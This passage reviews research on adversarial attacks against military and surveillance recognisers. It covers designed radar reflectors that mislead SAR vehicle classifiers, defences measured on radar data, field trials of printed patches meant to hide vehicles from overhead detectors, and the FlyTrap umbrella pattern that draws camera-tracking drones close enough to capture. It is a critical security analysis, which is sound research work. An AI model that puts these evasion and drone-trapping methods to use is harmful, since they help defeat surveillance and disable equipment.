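Here *O* is the process by which the radar turns a scene into an image, *s* is the scene with the vehicle, *r* is the set of reflectors and *a* is the viewing angle. The first term on the right is a measured MSTAR image and the second is calculated. The attack succeeds at angle *a* if the classifier mislabels the combined image.

The fooling rate reached 99.2 percent when the opponent knew the angle exactly, but in that case the researchers tested the attack on the same image they had used to design it. When one arrangement had to work from every angle, the rate was 69.1 percent. As a control, Lemeire and colleagues placed the same number of reflectors at random, still facing all round, and the rate fell to 7.4 percent. The bright spots alone therefore did little harm, and most of the effect came from weaknesses that the design exploited. The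 results were uneven and often weaker against networks other than the one used for the design.

The sum in the formula leaves out pulses that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector before they return. Such bounces can matter a great deal. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) gives the example of a bridge whose echoes reach the radar by different paths, so it appears as several bright lines that a viewer can mistake for several narrower bridges. The simulation also ignores cases in which the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector, which Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the range of angles the attack covers. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle.

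To carry out the attack, the opponent would also need good estimates of the radar's technical characteristics and would have to position every reflector precisely. Reflectors in the calculated positions might obstruct the vehicle's moving parts or its own sensors. If the vehicle moved relative to its background, the opponent would have to realign them. Peng and colleagues likewise found that their attack stayed effective only within a fairly narrow range of brightness and position.

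It is also unclear how much a high fooling rate would help an opponent. These classifiers must choose one of ten vehicles and have no output for an empty scene. A successful attack may make the classifier label a howitzer as a tank or a lorry, which could be serious if commanders treat the two types differently, but the system still reports a vehicle. Showing that reflectors can hide a vehicle would require testing them on a detector.

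### No published test with a real radar

In this literature, "physical" usually means that the simulated change obeys physical limits. Lemeire and colleagues say openly that they use the term this way. In a text they were still revising in October 2026, they state that no one has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, and that every evaluation in the field rests on simulation. In their 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues had likewise found only digital attacks on MSTAR classifiers. The simulations have become more realistic since then, but a physical demonstration is still missing.

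No one has publicly tested whether a calculated arrangement of reflectors would still mislead a classifier once a real radar had recorded the vehicle, the reflectors and the ground together, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The parts are well understood separately, since the echo model that Lemeire and colleagues build on agrees closely with measurements of real reflectors.

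A suitable experiment would record the same vehicle with and without reflectors, and with randomly placed reflectors as a control, then repeat the flight on another day and over other ground. Cost is probably no longer the obstacle it was in the 1990s, and the drone flights behind the ATRNet-STAR dataset show that researchers can collect such images. Until someone runs the experiment, the 69.1 percent is best read as a result about AConvNet and a simulator.

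### RAND's simulated reflectors

Zhang and colleagues did test a detector, a single network they trained to locate and identify the ten vehicle types in a public collection that places MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes. They then calculated how a small reflector would appear on radar and added the result to the images. The detector's mAP changed as follows.

| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Vehicles without reflectors | 57% |
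| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors scattered at random in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Reflectors on the vehicles lowered the detector's mAP by 25 points. The drop does not show how many vehicles the detector missed, because misclassifying a detected vehicle also lowers mAP. As in the Australian simulation, reflectors placed at random had little or no effect.

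Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call reflectors a poor tactical choice for hiding a vehicle, because the defender can retrain the detector to recognise vehicles despite the reflector (last row of the table) and because a reflector draws attention. Bright spots in radar images usually come from man-made objects, and simple image-processing software can find them without a neural network. The defender might then send a camera to the spot or ask an analyst to look.

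Lemeire and colleagues start from the opposite view, that an opponent has less need to be subtle because people find radar images hard to read and so rely on software. Which view is right depends on what the defender does with the image besides classifying it. A conspicuous reflector reveals the vehicle if the defender also checks for unusual bright spots and follows them up, but it does the opponent no harm if people see only the classifier's label.

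The retraining result is limited because the researchers tested the retrained detector on the kind of reflector, in the kind of position, that it had been retrained on. An opponent who learned of the update could change either, and the study did not test the detector against such changes. Retraining also requires the defender to know that reflectors are in use. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when it was important to notice quickly that the enemy had defeated a device and to replace it. They estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks and distributing new software only hours. The time needed to notice the attack is much less predictable. An attack that hides things produces no false report for anyone to question, so how soon anyone notices it depends on luck and on how often people spot-check the system.

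The study is also limited because the team used one detector and added the reflectors to image files. They did not measure the effect of image resolution or try larger reflectors, which they expect could obscure a whole scene. Zhang and colleagues mention transmitters that can insert noise or false objects into a radar image, but these exploit the radar itself and deceive human analysts as well as software. The team concludes that AI recognition does not appear to add a weakness to radar systems that an opponent would exploit in operations.

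That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. It is reasonable if an opponent wants to hide a vehicle behind a small reflector, but less convincing if the opponent wants the software to misidentify a vehicle. In the later simulation, a designed arrangement fooled the classifier about nine times as often as a random one.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining radar with cameras and intercepted radio signals, because an object that misleads one sensor is unlikely to mislead all three. They did not build or test such a system, and their case study shows that a simple majority vote can fail. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car with three kinds of sensor killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6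 seconds before the collision and discarded the tracking history each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous record of each object, so that a wrong label doesn't erase earlier tracking data.

### Defences measured on radar data

Adversarial training is the main defence that researchers have tested on radar data. Because the defence is built into the trained network, a test is adaptive, at least in the basic sense, if the researchers compute new attacks against that network. If they reuse attacks designed against an undefended network, they test only whether those attacks transfer, and the defence will usually look stronger than it is.

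Peng and colleagues trained one version of AConvNet on pixel attacks and another on their simulated reflecting points. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Test images | No defence | Trained on pixel attacks | Trained on reflecting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Pixel attack | 41.9% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
| One reflecting point | 39.6% | 39.3% | 80.8% |
| Two reflecting points | 17.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
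| Three reflecting points | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

Either kind of training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points, but each protected only against the kind of attack used in training. The network trained on pixel attacks was almost as vulnerable to reflecting points as the undefended one, and training on reflecting points made the network much worse against pixel attacks. That second network was still wrong more than half the time when attacked with three reflecting points.

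Peng and colleagues do not say explicitly that they recomputed the attacks for each defended network. The 13.4 percent result suggests that they did, because pixel attacks transferred very poorly between networks in their other tests. The attack in the test was also stronger than the version they used for training, which needed less computation. If so, the table contains these studies' only adaptive test of a defence against simulated reflectors. The attacker still knew the viewing angle and could rearrange the points for each image, so the test is harder than a real opponent could make it.

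The loss of accuracy varies between experiments. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, ordinary adversarial training reduced a network's accuracy on unaltered MSTAR images from 97.65 to 86.23 percent. The method also required many labelled images, which are scarce for radar. With only a tenth of the labels, accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply.

The paper also proposes a self-supervised variant, trained mostly without labels. The network first learns to give an image and its attacked version similar internal descriptions, then learns the vehicle classes from labelled examples. This variant lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.56 points and raised accuracy under the standard attack by 78.90 points. Combining it with ordinary adversarial training gave the best protection against almost all the attacks.

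Those gains come from a weak test. The researchers computed every attack against the undefended network and then showed the same altered images to the defended ones. An opponent who had obtained the defended network would attack that network directly. The paper warns that many defences give a false sense of robustness because their developers evaluate them only with simple attacks. The 78.90 points therefore show how well the defence resists attacks designed for the undefended network, and it could resist an adaptive attack much less well.

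*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* compares standard and adversarially trained versions of five networks under six white-box attacks. It finds large differences in robustness between network designs. All six attacks alter pixels, so the comparison does not cover reflecting objects.

Another possible defence is to estimate how uncertain the network is and send doubtful images to an analyst. The network's ordinary confidence score is a poor basis for this. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the undefended AConvNet's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 91.0 percent when an image contained three reflecting points. Training on such points lowered the average to 80.7 percent, which would still exceed many confidence thresholds.

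Disagreement between several networks might be a better warning. Three reflecting points fooled the network they were designed against 87.2 percent of the time but other networks only 25.7 percent on average, so a second network would often give a different answer. A proper test would need to include an opponent who knew about the check and tried to mislead it too, and to count the unaltered images that the check flagged. Networks are often wrong about unaltered images from new places, and if they disagree about most of those, analysts will have to review nearly every image.

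Robust networks also have to run on the hardware that carries the radar. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank three adversarially trained networks for reprogrammable chips, with small satellites in mind. Their method removes the parts that seem to matter least, attacks the network again after each removal, and stops when accuracy under attack has fallen by more than 5%. They then retrain the smaller network briefly on attacked images and store its numbers at lower precision.

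Before compression, one network correctly classified 97.57 percent of unaltered MSTAR images and 75.71 percent of attacked ones. Afterwards, the figures were 97.48 and 73.77 percent. On a small board similar in capacity to chips made for use in space, the time per image fell from 17.4 to 5.0 milliseconds. Another network shrank from 228 to 12.5 megabytes and lost about two points of accuracy under attack. Compression removes much of the computing burden of adversarial training, but it cannot make an already weak network accurate. On ship images, the most accurate network correctly classified only 54.5 percent of unaltered images and 42.4 percent of attacked ones before compression.

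The test was adaptive in the basic sense, since the researchers attacked each trained network with full knowledge of it. But they used only one standard method, a longer version of the attack used in training, with the same limit per pixel. They did not test reflecting objects, and the results of Peng and colleagues give little reason to expect that protection against pixel changes would extend to them.

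## Printed patches on vehicles seen from the air

Attacks on radar recognisers have so far only been simulated, but several teams have tested attacks on camera-based recognisers outdoors. They usually put an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern confined to one area, on or near a vehicle. Two field trials supply most of the evidence, and they reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at the University of Adelaide reported in 2021 that patches are a realistic threat to software that finds cars in overhead images. Researchers at RAND drove a Jeep with patches through the Mojave Desert and reported in 2022 that the patches were "entirely ineffective". The two teams tested at different heights and used different detectors and measures of success, which explains most of the disagreement.

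### The Adelaide trial

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained the object detector YOLOv3 on public overhead photographs of cars. The detector reached an mAP of 50 percent. They then filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The attack was white-box, and they designed the patterns on images of the same two places they used for testing. For the outdoor test, they printed the patterns and put them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around the cars.

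Their measure was the objectness score, the detector's confidence, between 0 and 1, that a box contains an object. They averaged a car's score over the video frames with the pattern and over the frames without it:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score with pattern}}{\text{average score without pattern}}$$

The roof patterns reduced the score in all nine combinations of car, light and movement that Du and colleagues filmed. They report reductions of 25 to 85 percent, although the largest in their results table is 80 percent. Two of the cars were filmed parked in the sun at both sites, which allows a rough comparison between the sites.

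| Car parked in the sun | Pattern on roof, 40 m | Pattern around car, 40 m | Pattern on roof, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| White | 72% | 25% | 25% |

Before the outdoor tests, Du and colleagues pasted the same designs into image files. In the digital images of the side street, the pattern around the car reduced the score by 81 percent on average, compared with 71 percent for the roof pattern, but outdoors the roof pattern worked better. The digital test also showed a larger effect in the car park (88 percent) than in the street, whereas outdoors the effect on the grey and white cars was smaller in the car park.

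A patch hides a car only if it lowers the car's score below the system's reporting threshold. Unpatched cars in the car park typically scored above 0.9. A 75 percent reduction lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.23, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car. A 25 percent reduction lowers it to 0.68, and the system still reports the car. On these averages, the patch would have hidden the white car from above the street but not from above the car park.

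### The RAND trial

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, deliberately chose harder conditions. They attached printed patches to a Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route, and hired a drone photographer to follow it around a desert property. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The Jeep threw up dust, trees partly hid it, and the sun caused glare.

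The team ran four versions of one detector on the footage. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were each trained further on a different source: satellite images, photographs taken from aircraft, or low-altitude drone footage of a Humvee. Each patch was a white-box attack on one version and a black-box attack on the others.

With the patches pasted into image files, all the detectors had an mAP close to zero, but the detector trained on everyday photographs had scored zero on overhead images before any attack, and the one trained on satellite images had scored only 5 percent. The Humvee detector's mAP fell from 71 to 2 percent, while its average recall fell only from 77 to 73 percent. It still found most of the Humvees. Its precision collapsed because it also reported many objects that were not there, most of them inside the patch.

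Outdoors, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. To check for mistakes, they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the detector again reported false objects on them. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But when they used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several printed patches attached, the detector reported no false objects on the patches, so the effect was lost even without a drone. Hartnett and colleagues suggest that differences in scale and lighting could be the cause.

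The same team's report for the Department of Defense describes the trial a little differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, patches disturbed the detectors at an altitude of about 100 feet (30 metres), but not above roughly that height. One detector, for example, put two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The two accounts are compatible if "worked as intended" means creating false objects on the patch or hiding the Jeep, because a Jeep reported as two objects has not been hidden. Still, a reader of the paper alone would conclude that the patches had no effect at any height.

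### Why the trials disagree

A camera can only pass on a pattern that it can resolve. The number of image pixels across an object is

$$n = \frac{s}{g},$$

where *s* is the object's width and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 2 metres wide fills 40 pixels if each covers 5 centimetres, and 13 pixels if each covers 15. With the same camera pointing straight down, doubling the height doubles *g* and halves *n*. The car may remain recognisable at 13 pixels, while the detail of a pattern on its roof has blurred into a few patches of colour.

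This fits what both teams saw. In Adelaide's tests the effect was strong at 40 metres and weaker for two of three cars at 60, while in RAND's footage it was absent above about 30. These heights do not match exactly, and height is an imperfect guide because the cameras, sites and patterns differed. The third Adelaide car, in the shade of the car park, still lost 79 percent of its score at 60 metres, though its score without a patch was already visibly lower than the others'.

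A digital attack at much longer range supports the same explanation. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO added a nearly invisible pattern to every frame of public videos of military vehicles such as the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier. At seven distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres, the pattern reduced the mAP of an infrared detector by 89 percent on average, while random noise of the same strength reduced it by about 1 percent. The pattern did not pass through a lens, so distance did not blur it. Like any digital attack, it requires access to the system, in this case to the video stream.

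Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale caused their failure, and their results support this. The digital patch for the satellite-image detector covered far more ground than a vehicle does, and the printed version was about forty times smaller in each direction. In a digital test, shrinking the patch or the image by only about a tenth removed the effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that a patch designed at one scale fails at another, but weaker evidence about a patch designed for the height and camera that will be used.

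The Adelaide team had the advantage of designing its patches on hundreds of images from the street and car park where it tested them, and those images resembled the detector's training data. RAND designed its patches on public satellite and aerial photographs, then tested them in a desert. The desert was also unlike its detectors' training data, and one detector often misidentified even the unpatched Jeep as a building. Hartnett and colleagues defend the mismatch by arguing that armies will often use lightly adapted models in places unlike their training data. That is reasonable, but when a detector already makes many mistakes, it is hard to tell how much a patch adds.

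The attacks also had different aims. Adelaide's patterns reduced the detector's confidence in the car they were on, whereas RAND's patches drew false detections to themselves and suppressed detections elsewhere in the image. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that attaching such a patch to a Jeep would not be a practical way to hide it, because a working patch would have covered the Jeep in false detections. They used a Jeep for convenience, to film the patch against many backgrounds. Adelaide averaged scores, while RAND judged some results by looking at frames, so a modest fall in confidence would have shown up in Adelaide's figures but could have gone unnoticed in RAND's assessment.

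Zhang and colleagues also estimate that, against a surveillance aircraft that may be 250 kilometres away, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, so only a nearly stationary target could use it. This argument is persuasive for high-flying aircraft and satellites but has little bearing on a small drone at 40 metres.

### Outdoor evidence since 2022

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026), a paper from Incheon National University in South Korea, appears to confirm the Adelaide result. Woo and Lee report that roof patterns reduced the objectness score outdoors to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal value. They describe filming a side street from about 40 metres and a car park from 60, with three cars "under our control".

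The outdoor results are Adelaide's data. Woo and Lee credit the Adelaide paper in the caption of their outdoor results table, and all eleven values are identical to Adelaide's. Their video frame counts, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, are the sums of Adelaide's frames with and without patterns (4,699 + 526 and 1,084 + 1,042). Only the digital experiments appear to be new, so Woo and Lee's paper adds no outdoor evidence. Its headline range also leaves out the weaker results from the car park.

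Woo and Lee suggest a reason for the reversal between digital and outdoor tests. A pattern around a car works by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in position or viewpoint can spoil the effect, while a roof pattern moves with the car. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it outdoors.

Because of the duplication, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses the same eleven measurements to support both sides of the argument. It cites Adelaide as showing that patches transfer to the physical world, and Woo and Lee, alongside RAND, as showing a large gap between digital and physical results.

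In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues physically tested printed decals designed for a camera looking almost straight down. They limited the design to colours their printer could reproduce and detail the camera could resolve. In simulation, the decals misled one model 12.1 percentage points more often than a comparison pattern did. The physical test detected no effect, but it could only establish that the true rate was below 13.3 percent. As the researchers point out, it therefore can't distinguish a decal that does nothing from one that works as well as it did in simulation.

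If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 12.1 percent therefore takes about 25 failures in a row. RAND recorded 22 sequences, some without patches. Even if all 22 counted as independent failed attempts, a success rate of about 14 percent would still be compatible with the result. Thousands of video frames add little evidence, because frames from one sequence share the same light, camera and patch.

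Other tests described as physical used scale models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) compared patches against several aircraft detectors and confirmed the results physically only with scaled-down set-ups. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes projecting patterns onto model vehicles fixed to a white board and photographing them with a smartphone. The patterns clearly lowered the detector's confidence. Such tests include the image quality lost through a real camera, which digital tests omit, but not the distance, weather or movement that a drone has to cope with.

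### How much a random pattern does

Anything that covers part of a vehicle makes it harder to recognise, so researchers need a control, such as a random pattern of the same size in the same place, before they can credit a patch's design. Several teams have run this control digitally. In the earliest study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, also from TNO, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) worked with the Dutch defence ministry and pasted patterns onto aircraft in overhead images.

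| Digital test | No pattern | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues, aircraft, larger pattern | 100% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Adhikari and colleagues, aircraft, smaller pattern | 100% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Woo and Lee, cars, pattern on roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Woo and Lee, cars, pattern around car | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, aircraft-photo detector | 45% | 27% | 0% |
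| Hartnett and colleagues, Humvee detector | 71% | 71% | 2% |

The figures are average precision for the aircraft and mAP for the rest. Unpatched aircraft score 100 percent by definition, because Adhikari and colleagues treated the detector's output on the original images as the correct answer. Designed patterns lowered scores more than random ones in every row, but the share of the drop that a random pattern could produce varied widely. On the roofs of Woo and Lee's cars, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the designed pattern's 50-percentage-point drop, while on the Humvee it had no effect.

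Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of a control of the same size from every result. None of the four detectors they tried was misled more than 2.6 percentage points more often by the designed decal than by the control. The difference was larger for some segmentation models, which assign a class to each pixel instead of drawing boxes. They conclude that most of the decal's success against detectors before this subtraction comes from simply having an object on the vehicle.

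Adelaide's outdoor trial had no such control. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, where the patterns reduced the score by 29 percent on roofs in the street and 51 percent in the car park. Outdoors in the street, the designed patterns reduced it by 66 to 80 percent, well above the digital result for random patterns, so the design probably contributed. In the car park, the reductions were 49 percent for the grey car and 25 percent for the white one, no more than random patterns achieved digitally. The trial therefore can't establish whether a plain sheet of paper would have done as well there.

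### What an opponent has to know

In both trials, the attacker had full knowledge of at least one detector, which a real opponent would rarely have. Secrecy helped little in RAND's separate experiment with a small photograph classifier, where accuracy fell from 73 percent to 8 percent under a white-box attack and to 18 percent under a black-box one.

The team then tried to make the black-box attacker's task harder. They blurred the images used to train the attacker's substitute model, to simulate the two sides having different cameras, but accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent. They also tested two ways for the defender to recover some secrecy. In the first, the defender split the training data among three separate models and could replace the one in service if its details leaked. Because each model learned from only a third of the data, its accuracy under the same black-box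 attack was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for the full model. In the second, the defender scrambled the pixels in a secret way before they reached the network. This made the attacks much less effective but lowered the network's accuracy without an attack by 20 percent.

The experiment provides little evidence about patches because the attacker altered every pixel of the image file, and the photographs were tiny and showed single objects such as dogs and ships. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the black-box attack did so well because the image collection is very uniform, so any substitute model trained on it ends up similar to the target. They recommend repeating the test on models in military service.

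Direct evidence on patches is mixed. In digital tests by Lian and colleagues, patches reduced average precision by up to 87.9 percent against a known detector and 85.5 percent against an unknown one, so in the best cases, not knowing the detector seems to have made the attack almost no weaker. Shrestha and colleagues, however, found hardly any effect on detectors beyond that of a control.

Changing the sensor weakens a patch more than changing the detection model does. Van Lier and colleagues found that the pattern designed for daytime infrared video lowered mAP by up to 97 percent against the detector and sensor it was designed for, but by 29 percent on visible-light video of the same vehicles. The visible-light pattern lowered mAP by 7 percent on daytime infrared video and 2 percent on nighttime infrared video. An opponent who doesn't know which type of camera is overhead would therefore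 have a much harder task than one who knows the camera but not the detection model.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on how well their own patches worked. Suppose that a patch on a moving vehicle fools the detector in 99 percent of frames. They calculate that the software would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow it. With *p* the share of frames in which the patch works and *f* the number of frames per second, the average wait for a detection is

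$$T = \frac{1}{f\,(1-p)} = \frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

According to a note in the report, the assumptions are 30 frames per second and errors that are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. The second assumption is weak because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a patch that works in one will almost certainly work in the next. Van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame of video because neighbouring frames contained almost no new information.

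Correlation between frames leaves the 1 percent detection rate unchanged but groups the detections together. If they came in one-second runs of 30 frames, there would be one run every 3,000 frames, or 100 seconds, on average. The software would detect the vehicle for one second and then miss it for an average of 99 seconds, in which time a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel about a kilometre.

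Even if errors were independent, tracking would be harder than the figure suggests. A single detection may be a false alarm, so tracking software commonly waits for several close together. If it required detections in two consecutive frames, the average wait with independent errors would be about 10,100 frames, or more than five and a half minutes. Accepting any two detections within ten seconds would succeed in about four out of five ten-second periods, but would also let more false tracks through. Detections that come in runs are better for starting a track than independent ones, once a run arrives.

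A weaker form of the argument still holds. A patch that works from most angles will fail from some, and a drone that keeps circling will eventually reach one of them. How long that takes depends on the flight path and the patch, and 3.3 seconds is close to the best case for the defender. The argument doesn't apply to a satellite that takes one picture on each pass. The 99 percent figure is hypothetical and deliberately generous to the attacker.

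### Conspicuous patches and cheaper alternatives

Patches that fool software tend to be easy to see. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, at the US laboratory IQT Labs, tested whether software could find the patches themselves. He measured detection by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

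Van Etten first trained a detector to find ten patches from earlier studies, pasted onto satellite images. It found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.999. He then designed 24 new patches for buses, cars, lorries and vans in drone images. They lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but a second detector, trained to look for patches, found them with an average F1 of 0.68. The patches were easier to detect than the unpatched vehicles, with an F1 24 percent higher.

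The patch detector was trained on ten of the 24 patches. It found most of the others about as well as those ten, but almost entirely missed two that looked unlike its training examples, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. An opponent who knows that the defender is looking for patches would try to design one that also looks unlike the training examples. All of Van Etten's tests were digital, and he leaves open how many patches a defender would need for training. Two US research programmes, GARD and SABER, have since worked on defences.

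Adhikari and colleagues assume that an operator sees only what the software has detected, so an aircraft the software misses will go unnoticed even if the patch on its wing is conspicuous. They present patches as more practical than camouflage nets for large objects, because a net big enough for an aircraft or a ship takes time to put up and may leave the outline recognisable, whereas a patch covers only a small part of the object.

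Hartnett and colleagues argue the opposite, drawing on a 2018 critique by Gilmer and co-workers of the threat models in this research. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and co-workers found many of them contrived because simpler attacks would have the same result. A carefully designed sticker might stop a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign, but so would covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down. By this standard, a patch matters only if it works at least as well as a net, a tarpaulin or a coat of paint for the same effort. Zhang and colleagues add that they could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspect that researchers had selected their best examples.

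The criticism is sound as a rule for judging research, but RAND did not apply it to vehicles. Hartnett and colleagues say that they tested no conventional camouflage. The RAND report's only direct comparison of a designed alteration with a simpler method concerns sound recordings. Software correctly identified the speakers 82 percent of the time. The designed alteration reduced this to 70 percent, and a simple loss of recording quality reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison favoured the simple method, because the designed alteration was meant to mislead software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers.

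A net hides a vehicle from people as well as software and doesn't depend on which detector the opponent uses, but the crew has to remove it before driving off. The Adelaide roof patches still reduced the detector's score by 66 and 71 percent on moving cars. Neither trial compared a patch, a net and a plain sheet of the same size on one vehicle filmed from the same heights. That comparison is needed to tell whether a patch is worth using.

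## FlyTrap, an attack on drones that follow a target by camera

In the outdoor patch trials, researchers filmed vehicles and then ran a detector on the footage, so the detector's mistakes did not affect where the camera went. A drone that follows a target automatically steers by its software's output, so a mistake changes what its camera sees next. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested how an opponent could exploit this, in a University of California, Irvine study presented in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego. When the person being followed opened an umbrella with a printed pattern, the drone flew closer instead of keeping its distance. The attack worked on three commercial drones whose software the researchers could not inspect, though it never brought the most advanced of the three within arm's reach.

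### How a drone keeps its distance

The user first draws a box around the target on the controller's screen. A tracker, a neural network that follows one chosen object, then compares each new image with the first and outputs a box around the best match, with a confidence score. Unlike a detector, which searches each image independently for all objects of the classes it knows, a tracker searches only the area around its last box. The size of that area depends on the size of the box, so an error in one image affects the search in the next.

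The control software steers by the box. It turns or shifts the drone to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and flies forward or back to keep the box the size it was at the start. This works because of a simple relation between size and distance:

$$p = \frac{f\,s}{d}$$

Here *p* is the target's length in the image, *s* its real length, *d* its distance and *f* the camera's focal length. If a person's image shrinks to half its length, the person is twice as far away, and the drone flies forward until the image returns to its original length.

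A single camera cannot tell a distant object from a small one, since halving *s* has the same effect on *p* as doubling *d*. The control software assumes that *s* never changes. If the tracker reports a box around only part of the target, the software treats the target as having moved away. Suppose that the reported box always has a fraction *r* of the correct length, and that the drone started at distance *d*₀. The drone stops advancing when the reported length equals the original one:

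$$\frac{r f s}{d} = \frac{f s}{d_0}, \quad\text{so}\quad d = r\,d_0.$$

If the drone starts 12 metres from its target, a box three quarters of the correct length brings it to 9 metres, and a box half the correct length brings it to 6. It stays at that distance because the reported box is back to its original size and the software has nothing left to correct. If the error grows as the drone comes nearer, the drone keeps closing in. Engineers call such a system a closed loop because its output (the drone's movement) alters its next input (the picture).

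### Pulling a drone closer and shaking it off

Most earlier attacks on trackers tried to make them lose the target, but the drone's operator can then select it again. Xie and colleagues instead designed FlyTrap to pull the drone closer, which they call a distance-pulling attack, because a drone that comes close enough is permanently out of action. An opponent who catches it can also take it apart or use its flight logs to identify the pilot.

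The FlyTrap paper defines success by three distances. Nine metres is the reach of a net gun, 6 metres is the range of a known method of interfering with a drone's obstacle-avoidance cameras, and half a metre is close enough to hit the drone by hand.

The tracker still reports the right person in roughly the right place with high confidence and gets only the size wrong, so nothing prompts the drone to warn its user that it has lost the target. This error is neither a miss nor a false alarm. Xie told Military.com, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), that an attacker "could actually control the drone's behavior". That slightly overstates the results, since the tests showed only that a person could draw the drone towards the umbrella, not send it elsewhere.

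### Ten flights with each drone

The three products were the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which Xie and colleagues chose as leading consumer models. The demonstrations took place on a campus sports field, according to the university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026). The researchers flew each drone ten times and used its altitude and markers on the ground to calculate its final distance.

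| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DJI Neo | HoverAir X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 12 m | about 2 m | about 2 m |
| Came within 9 m | 6 of 10 flights | already closer | already closer |
| Came within 6 m | 3 of 10 flights | already closer | already closer |
| Came within 0.5 m | 0 of 10 flights | 6 of 10 flights | 8 of 10 flights |

An error of only a quarter in the length of the box is enough to bring the drone from 12 metres to 9, and in four of its ten flights the Mini 4 Pro did not come that close. The two smaller drones did much worse, but their makers set them to follow at about 2 metres, where a person could nearly reach them without any pattern. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two lack the checks on the tracker's state that DJI's more advanced models make, and so speed towards a target that seems to be moving away. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, adds that the HoverAir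 X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing on board to check its camera against.

Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent, and zero successes are compatible with a rate of up to about 31 percent.

In a black-box test, the researchers designed patterns against publicly available trackers and then tried the printed umbrellas on the drones. Only one pattern worked, and it worked on all three products. The success rates are therefore for the best of several patterns. An opponent would need a drone of the same model to find out which pattern works, and consumer drones are easy to get.

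Digital tests would have predicted a weaker result. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful in a video frame if the tracker, with enough confidence, drew a box smaller than a set share of the umbrella's area, and they averaged the success rate over a range of settings. The most transferable pattern scored only 18.2 percent on average against trackers it was not designed for. But this measure is strict, since an attack that reliably cut the box to half the umbrella's area would score about 50 percent, although it could pull a drone far closer. A real flight also has hundreds of frames in which the tracker can make an error, and a tracker carries its errors into later frames.

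The researchers repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, a control that the Adelaide patch trial lacked in its outdoor tests, and none of the drones reacted. One of the patterns that failed had nearly the same range of brightness as the one that worked. So neither covering the person nor changing the brightness of the scene explains the result.

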